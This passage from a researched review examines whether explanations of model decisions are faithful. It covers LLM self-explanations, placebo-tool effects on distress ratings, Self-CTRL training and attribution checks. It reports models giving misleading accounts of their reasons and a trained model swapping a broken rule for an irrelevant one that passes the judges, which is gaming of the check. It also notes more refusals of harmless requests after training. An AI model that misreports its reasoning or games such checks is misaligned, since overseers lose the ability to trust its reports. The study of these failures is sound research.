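If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it gains 10 of the 30 possible percentage points, so the NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means the explanation made predictions worse.

All 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, had a positive average NSG, from 11% to 37%. The explanations clearly helped, and Mayne and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Hong and Roth that also had positive results. But the explanations left most wrong predictions uncorrected. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of this. For one model with an NSG of 35%, an ideal predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 91%.

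Much of the benefit also didn't depend on the model explaining itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

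Self-explanations helped the predictors more than another model's explanations did in every model family, which is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. *Introspective Coupling* reported a similar result. But the predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the gain from another model's explanations. The explanations probably helped mostly by giving a sensible account of why any model would give that answer.

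In about 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, though the predictors might have got some of those cases wrong without the explanation too. In one example, a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

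Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes. That is worrying because concealed preferences matter most on such questions. Mayne and colleagues also note that the models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that results might differ for a model trying to hide them.

### A tool that only claimed to help

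Models also describe their own state, with statements such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm stuck". In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) applied the invariance check to these verbal reports by changing something that should not affect them.

In one experiment, four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. Nobody told them that success was impossible. With every action, the models had to describe their "current processing state" in words and rate it from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

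The models also had a tool that was described as clearing "accumulated state" and returning the system to a neutral baseline. Its description suggested using it after noticing "elevated processing strain". The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In control runs, the models instead had a tool that reported all services were running normally. Each model did ten runs with each tool.

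After a model used the relief tool, its rating fell by 1.17 points on average. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. The task was no closer to completion, and none of the 200 runs in the whole study succeeded. These are the average changes for each model:

| Model | Relief tool | Neutral tool | Relief tool, told to ignore its wording |
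|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 | −0.48 (few uses) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 | never used it |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 | −2.41 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 | −1.12 |

The neutral tool is an important control because models chose when to use the tools. They might have used the relief tool when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool's smaller effect suggests that this was not the whole explanation. For GPT-5.1, however, the difference between the tools was small enough to be due to chance. Sending the relief message at random moments would have been a cleaner test.

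For the last column, Szeider told the models that the tool's language was cosmetic and that their ratings should reflect only whether submissions were succeeding. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell, and Claude stopped using the tool. Gemini's figure of −2.41 probably overstates the drop, because one run with almost no change supplied 17 of the 45 observations but counted as a single run. The plain average across observations was −1.71.

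Szeider also tried to separate the effect of the tool's description from that of its message. Ratings fell by 1.29 points with the original description and a "neutral" message, so he concludes that the description is the main cause. But the test didn't fully separate the two effects, because the neutral message still included the statement that the processing state "has been reset", and the neutral description still included the offer of "a fresh start".

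It is harder to say whether the reports were unfaithful. Szeider cautions that the description may have changed the model's internal state, and the ratings may have tracked that change. Similarly, a patient who reports less pain after taking a sugar pill isn't lying. The caveat is stronger than it may seem because, except in the runs with the extra instruction, the models had to rate their processing state, not their progress. The tool's message described that state as back to normal, and a model that took the message at face value would have accepted this.

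Either way, he concludes, such ratings are poor evidence of how a task is going. This is a reasonable conclusion for developers who use a model's stated confidence to decide when to intervene. If that confidence rises with a tool that is said to improve calibration but does nothing, they should look for another signal.

### Training a model to match its own descriptions

Developers can also train a model to give explanations that agree with its behaviour. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) do this using two sessions. In one, the model describes how it handles a certain kind of request, and in the other it receives a request of that kind. A scoring rule rates how well the description fits the behaviour, and training makes high-scoring combinations of the two more likely. This can change the descriptions, the behaviour or both.

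The first experiment used imaginary coins, for which the correct description is known. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. It also learned to state that chance for 50 of the coins, while its training data for the other 50 contained only flips.

They then trained its descriptions of 40 of the remaining coins, using only its own simulated flips. If a series contains h heads and t tails, stating a probability p earns

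(h × ln p + t × ln(1 − p)) / (h + t)

If a coin lands heads 70 times and tails 30 times, a stated probability of heads of 0.7 scores −0.61, 0.5 scores −0.69 and 0.9 scores −0.76. The probability that matches the flips scores best, and a vague answer isn't possible.

The researchers set aside the last ten coins to test whether the ability would carry over. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than always giving the average. On these ten coins, the trained model scored 0.63 against the true probabilities. A model that had been told the true probabilities for the other 90 coins scored 0.69, so learning from its own behaviour worked almost as well. For coins spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, an R² of 0.63 means a typical error of about 0.16, so the model might describe a 0.7 coin as 0.54 or 0.86.

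The second experiment was about refusals. For requests in categories such as discrimination or privacy, the model generated a rule about what it would and would not write. Eight judges, all copies of the original Llama model with different instructions about ethics, assessed whether the model's response to a particular request followed the rule. The researchers used 756 training requests from eight categories and held out two other categories. Agreement between rules and responses rose in the held-out categories as well.

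To check the rules independently, they gave them to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, it predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. In another, it wrote requests that Llama ought to refuse according to its own rule, and the researchers checked whether it did:

| What they trained | NSG from the stated rule | Refused when its rule said it should |
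|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −9% | 36% |
| Descriptions | 81% | 92% |
| Behaviour | −29% | 62% |
| Both | 66% | 91% |

Training the behaviour also made the model safer. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%. But the model refused about 10% of ordinary harmless requests, up from 1%.

### What the check is worth after training

The paper's appendix gives examples of how the descriptions improved. One request was for a company policy giving an AI assistant "ultimate control" over which projects to prioritize. The original model wrote the policy, although its rule for requests about AI and human control was to limit what it would say about its own workings. None of the eight judges found that the response followed the rule.

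After training on descriptions, the model still wrote the policy. Its rule for the same category now ruled out suicide methods and instructions for hacking credit card systems or causing physical harm. All eight judges agreed that the response followed this rule. They should have answered "no", because their instructions were to do so if a rule was irrelevant to the request. In other examples, the model also replaced a relevant rule that it had broken with an irrelevant one that was easy to follow.

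This also affects how to interpret the rise from 36% to 92%. If a rule forbids only instructions for serious crimes, Gemini will write requests about serious crimes, and the model would probably have refused most of those before training. The researchers also chose some training settings using a small part of the same test.

The NSG result is harder to dismiss, because the borderline requests didn't depend on the rule. A rule that lists only extreme harms implies that the model will help with almost everything else. If it does, the new rules describe it more accurately than the old ones, and Gemini could use them to predict the model's behavior better. But someone reading the rule on AI and human control still wouldn't learn how the model handles requests on that subject.

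Pres and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In early attempts, the model's rules often became principles as vague as "be safe", which almost any response can satisfy. To prevent this, they asked for specific criteria, used several judges and penalized needless refusals. But when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 8B, which rarely refuses anything, its agreement scores were high from the start and its rules became barely more useful for prediction. Self-consistency training had a similar problem in graph networks, where one network learned to return nearly the whole graph as its explanation.

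Training a model on a check can make passing it weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful. Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful ones and 30% of the unfaithful ones pass. An explanation that passes then has a 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75% chance of being faithful. If half are still faithful after training, but 98% of the faithful ones and 90% of the unfaithful ones now pass, that chance falls to 52%.

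Training may also have made more of the explanations faithful. If 80% now are, an explanation that passes the check has an 81% chance of being faithful. That is higher than before the training, but passing adds only one percentage point to the 80%, which we could measure only with a different test. The coin experiment had such a test, because the researchers knew each coin's true probability and had left ten coins out of the training. Most explanations can't be compared with a known answer, so developers who train on one check need to keep others out of training, preferably ones that a vague or irrelevant explanation would fail.

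## Working out what a failed check says about the model

An explanation can fail a check because of the model, the explainer, the support function or the rule that selects features. It can also fail when nothing is wrong. To find the cause, a tester has to change one of these four at a time, ideally starting with the changes that take the least work.

### The order of the tests

Suppose an explanation from the bank changed under re-explanation. The tester could proceed as follows:

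1. Fix the random seed and the version of the model, then repeat the check.
2. Record the model's prediction in every round.
3. If the prediction held while the explanation changed, see which features moved.
4. If the prediction changed, replace the zeros with something else, such as values from other customers' records (or, for a photograph, a blur).
5. Train the model to handle inputs with missing parts, then repeat the check.
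6. Run the check on a model that has a known reason for its predictions, because the tester planted it.

Before fixing the seed, the tester should explain the original application using several seeds. If the explanation varies as much between seeds as it did between rounds, noise alone could account for the failure.

The record should contain probabilities as well as classes. Suppose the probability of refusal is 0.94 for the original application and 0.90, 0.52 and 0.51 in the next three rounds. The class never changes, but the probability falls sharply in the second round, so the features that disappeared in that round need a closer look.

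### When the prediction holds

If the prediction hardly moved, the next step is to check the scores from before the selection. Suppose the rule keeps every feature that scores at least 1, and the score for debts falls from 1.02 to 0.98. Debts disappear from the explanation only because the cut-off lies between the two scores.

A fall from 3 to 1 needs another explanation, probably that the score depended on a feature removed in an earlier round, as with the context-driven edges in graph networks. Restoring the removed features one at a time should show which one. If the score for debts returns to 3 when the tester restores the time at the address, the failed check has revealed that the model uses the two features together.

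The feature that moved may also be unnecessary for the prediction. The tester can check this by changing that feature in the original application and seeing whether the prediction changes. Even if the prediction stays the same, the feature could still be part of a correct explanation, because a decision can have more than one sufficient reason.

### Two correct reasons for one decision

Suppose the bank refuses an application whenever

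(a AND b) OR (c AND d)

is true, where a is missed payments, b is high debts, c is a low income and d is a recent change of address. For an applicant with all four, {a, b} and {c, d} are both correct explanations. An explainer that searches at random for a small sufficient set might return either, so it can fail a repeatability check without ever making a mistake.

Both answers pass re-explanation. If the explainer returns {a, b}, the support function sets c and d to false. The bank still refuses, and {a, b} is now the only sufficient pair, so the explainer returns it again. The same happens with {c, d}.

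Explainers that score features separately have more trouble with this rule. Removing any one feature leaves the other pair intact, so each feature seems to have no effect. Shapley values, measured against an applicant with none of the four problems, give each feature 0.25. Picking the top two then requires breaking a four-way tie. Only two of the six possible pairs are sufficient, so breaking the tie at random produces an insufficient pair, such as {a, c}, two times out of three. Given such a pair, the bank would approve the application on the next pass. The top-two rule causes this failure, though the tester might blame the model or the support function.

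After finding {a, b}, the tester can look for other reasons by setting a to false and searching again, then restoring a and doing the same with b. Setting both to false together is quicker but can miss a reason that overlaps with the first. If the rule were (a AND b) OR (a AND c), setting both a and b to false would end the refusal, and the tester would miss {a, c}, which is also sufficient.

The applicant needs to hear about both pairs, because someone told only about {a, b} might pay off the debts, apply again and be refused again because of {c, d}.

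Some measures of faithfulness would give both of these explanations the worst possible score. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* discusses a measure that combines sufficiency with necessity. Necessity requires that changing the explanation changes the prediction. Removing {a, b} doesn't change the refusal, so {a, b} scores zero for necessity and zero overall.

The paper also shows that a sufficient explanation may not reveal which rule a model follows. One of its models checks whether a graph has at least one edge, and another checks whether every node has an edge. Both output yes for a triangle, and any single edge is a smallest sufficient explanation for both. A user who saw only that edge couldn't tell the two models apart, even if the explanation passed re-explanation many times.

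### When the prediction changes

If the prediction changed, the cause may be the zeros rather than a feature missing from the explanation. Suppose the bank's training data recorded an income of zero only for students whose parents had guaranteed the loan, and the model learned to approve them. The model refuses an applicant with an ordinary income, and the explainer keeps debts and missed payments but not income. The support function therefore sets income to zero, which makes the application look like one from a student with a guarantor, and the model approves it.

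The tester could instead fill in the incomes of 100 other customers, one at a time. If the model refuses in 96 cases, debts and missed payments were enough at nearly any income, and the zero caused the approval. If it refuses in only 40, income mattered and the explanation should have included it.

Other replacements have weaknesses too. A blurred photograph still shows large shapes, so the model may make the same prediction from a part of the image that the explanation left out. Values from other records can form impossible combinations, like the network traffic that LIME generated. They also bring back randomness, so the tester should use the same 100 customers in every round.

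### Inputs unlike anything in training

Swapping support functions doesn't help if they all produce inputs unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues (2019) observed that when a model does worse on masked inputs (those with some features removed or replaced), it is hard to tell whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit them with the most concrete argument about this problem.

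Hase and colleagues think this argument isn't strong enough. They say that for a particular trained model, the cause of the change is clear, because the tester replaced some features and the output changed. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, and the model's response to an unfamiliar input depends partly on other things, such as the random weights it started with.

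Their example is a language model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, the explainer replaces the word with a blank marker, which never appeared in the training data for this task. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive and the blank 50%. The word then seems to contribute 45 percentage points. Another training run might produce a model that also gives "excellent" 95% but gives the blank 90%, so the word seems to contribute only 5. The two models learned the same thing about "excellent", and the difference comes from their predictions for the blank, which neither had any data to learn from.

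Hase and colleagues address this by including masked inputs in training. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. They also compared five ways of removing words without changing the training. Some worked better than others, but training on masked inputs was much more effective. They don't claim that this training completely removes the influence of the random seed.

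If an explanation fails on the original model and a similar one passes on the adapted model, unfamiliar inputs probably caused the failure. But the adapted model is a different model, so this doesn't show that the explanation was right about the original. The bank could avoid this problem by using the adapted model for its real decisions, if it can accept the loss of accuracy.

Training on masked inputs also teaches a model to infer what is missing. If customers with missed payments usually have high debts, the adapted model may refuse an application that shows only the missed payments because such applications were usually refused in its training data. The explanation would then pass because missed payments predict a refusal, even if they wouldn't cause one by themselves.

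The explainer may also be bad at finding sufficient features. Hase and colleagues compared several explainers, including LIME and integrated gradients, with a random search given the same computing budget. Only one method, a search procedure they designed, consistently did better. A tester should therefore run a random search too. If the search finds a smaller set of features that preserves the prediction, the explainer missed that set.

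### A model with a planted reason

None of these steps compares the explanation with a known answer. To get one, the tester can keep the bank's application records but replace the past decisions with those a simple rule would give, such as refusing everyone with two or more missed payments. A model of the same type, trained on these records, should learn that rule. The tester can confirm this by changing only the missed payments, then only the other details, and checking which changes affect the decision.

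Planting a reason in photographs takes more care. If every photograph of a cat has a coloured square in the corner, the model could use either the cat or the square to predict the label. The tester should mix up the labels so that only the square predicts them.

The tester then runs the check with the same explainer, selection rule and support function as before. Suppose 40% of explanations failed on the real model. If 35% fail on the planted model, most of the failures could come from the method. If only 2% fail, the real model is a more likely cause, although it may also be more complicated than the planted one. Planting a rule with two sufficient pairs would show whether the method works on a harder case.

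Explanations that pass also need checking. If the explainer names income for a model that uses only missed payments, and the explanation still passes, the check has missed an error. Counting such cases helps estimate how reliable a pass is, as it did for the graph networks trained to display irrelevant nodes.

This table lists the main patterns and what to try next:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
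|---|---|---|
| Different explanations for the same input | Sampling noise, or several sufficient reasons | Fix the seed, then test each explanation for sufficiency |
| Prediction holds, and features near the cut-off come and go | Selection rule | Compare the scores and move the cut-off slightly |
| Prediction holds, but one score changes a lot | The feature works together with one that an earlier round removed | Restore the removed features one at a time |
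| Prediction changes with only one support function | Misleading replacement values | Use values from real records |
| Prediction changes with every support function | Missing features, or unfamiliar inputs | Run a random search, then train on masked inputs |
| Check fails on the original model but passes on the adapted one | Unfamiliar inputs | Use the adapted model, or test the original in another way |
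| Check also fails on the planted model | Explainer, selection rule or support function | Fix the method before judging the real model |
| A tiny change to the input changes the explanation | Sampling noise, or a model that changes sharply | Fix the seed, then query the model at nearby inputs |

### What a pass leaves open

An explanation can pass every test in the table and still not answer the question that the applicant is most likely to ask, which is what would change the decision. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that many attributions can't reliably answer it. Their theorem covers explainers with two properties:

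- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for the reference data.
- Linear: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which researchers often list as advantages. But these properties make the scores depend on how the model behaves far from the input.

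Suppose two banks use different models, and each adds a number of points for income to the points for everything else. Here are the points for four incomes, with straight lines in between:

| Income | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| £25,000 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| £30,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| £35,000 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| £50,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The applicant earns £30,000, and the reference is a customer who earns £50,000. Because the explainer is complete and linear, income must score 3 − 2 = +1 at both banks. But a small rise in income would help the applicant at Bank A and hurt them at Bank B. Repeating the explanation doesn't reveal this difference, because as long as the explainer keeps income, it stays at £30,000 and scores +1 in every round.

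The theorem says that models like these exist for any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user wants to know whether a rise in income would help. Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when it would, and specificity is the chance of a correct answer when it wouldn't, each for the least favourable model. For any method of answering from the scores alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

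Guessing does just as well. Always saying "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

This result holds only if the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the reference data include values outside the range the user is asking about. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple bends outside it. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and for them the attributions answer the question correctly.

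The theorem also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually misleading. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response for between a quarter and a half of the models in a family of very simple curves.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples from each dataset, they tested whether each explanation method could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

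The theorem does not apply to plain gradients because they are not complete. At £30,000 the gradient is positive for Bank A and negative for Bank B, which is correct for a small enough change. It does not show the effect of a larger change, such as a rise to £50,000, which would lower the score at both banks.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring whole groups of features can avoid it. Group scores would help with the bank's two-pair rule, where the four features had equal individual scores but either pair, {a, b} or {c, d}, was sufficient.

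Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If an applicant wonders whether earning £32,000 would help, the bank can run the same application through the model with that income, which answers the question in one query without an explainer.

Questions about a whole range of values need more queries. To find out whether a model responds to a feature anywhere within a range of width δ, the tester can try n random values. If a response has to reach at least ε to matter, and the output can't change faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting it is at least

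1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

A response needs a width of at least 2ε/L to rise from zero to ε and fall back, so each random value has at least a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of landing where the response is nonzero. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, that chance is 40%, and five queries detect the response 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries.

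### How people react to inconsistent explanations

If users noticed contradictions and relied less on a model because of them, they would have some protection even when nobody had run these tests. Researchers have done few experiments on this, and the two most relevant give only limited reassurance.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 American adults each answered eight difficult factual questions. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of the responses were wrong, half included an explanation and half included links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong.

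Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. These were the results for wrong answers:

| Explanation of the wrong answer | Agreed with Theta | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
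| Consistent | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Contradictory | 69.7% | 30.3% |
| None | 73.2% | 26.8% |

Contradictions between an answer and its explanation reduced people's agreement with the answer, but only to about the level for answers without an explanation. Seven in ten people still accepted a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it.

Kim and colleagues didn't create the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. The contradictory explanations also contained the facts needed to work out the right answer, and those facts may have helped people as much as the contradiction did. No explanation for a correct answer contradicted itself, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also make people reject correct answers.

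Each contradiction also appeared within a single response, where it is easiest to notice. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and one said they trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. But most bank customers see only one explanation of a refusal, so they have nothing to compare it with.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, tested changes in explanations over time. In their first experiment, people decided whether mushrooms were poisonous with the help of a model that showed its prediction and the two most important features according to SHAP. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced they had updated the model. All participants then saw the same 15 new mushrooms with the same predictions, but their explanations differed. One group saw the top two features the old model would have given. For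 the others, an average of 60% or 10% of the features matched those of the old model.

The participants noticed when the explanations changed, but Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that this affected how often they followed the model's advice. A second experiment, about the risk of borrowers defaulting on loans, had the same result. People knew more about this subject, and in this experiment the new explanations did affect how much they said they trusted the model, depending on whether the explanations fitted better or worse with what they already believed. This suggests that they were judging the explanations by plausibility rather than faithfulness.

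The announcement gave the participants a good reason to expect changes, and they never learned whether the predictions were right. A failed repeatability check produces two conflicting explanations of the same decision from the same model, and participants might react differently to that. Neither experiment tested this.

### Telling people why an explanation differs

Users may also be too forgiving of updates. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. It also cites research in which simply telling people about an update helped restore trust after a failure. An announcement can therefore increase trust without evidence that the model has improved.

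In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system should stand by its earlier explanations, as a person would, or give a reason for departing from them. A bank might tell a customer that it refused a loan because of two missed payments, then approve the customer's neighbour, who also missed two. The bank could simply acknowledge that the cases differ, but it would be better to say that the neighbour earns £20,000 more and to support this with an earlier case that lies between the two.

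What the bank should tell the customer depends on the cause that the tests identified. If the bank updated its model, it can say so. If there were two sufficient reasons, it should give both. If the difference came from sampling noise, nothing about the customer explains it, and the bank should correct its method instead of inventing a reason.

Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, propose an index that predicts each new SHAP score from earlier ones and measures how far the actual score departs from the prediction. They tested it on simulated data with two models that they trained once and then left unchanged. The explanations for one class shifted repeatedly as the data changed, even though the models' predictions remained accurate, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would miss shifts like these.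 The index can show when an explanation changed, but it doesn't identify the cause.

Dix and colleagues also suggest ways to prevent inconsistencies. One is to create artificial training examples near an earlier case, with labels that fit that case's explanation. Another is to store each explanation as a rule and use that rule, instead of the model, for later similar cases. They don't test any of their proposals on users, and they leave conflicting explanations of the same input for later work.

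Storing explanations as rules would make the bank more consistent, but if the first explanation was wrong, the bank would repeat the mistake with every similar applicant. Comparing later decisions with the explanation would no longer reveal the mistake, because the bank would have used the explanation to make those decisions.
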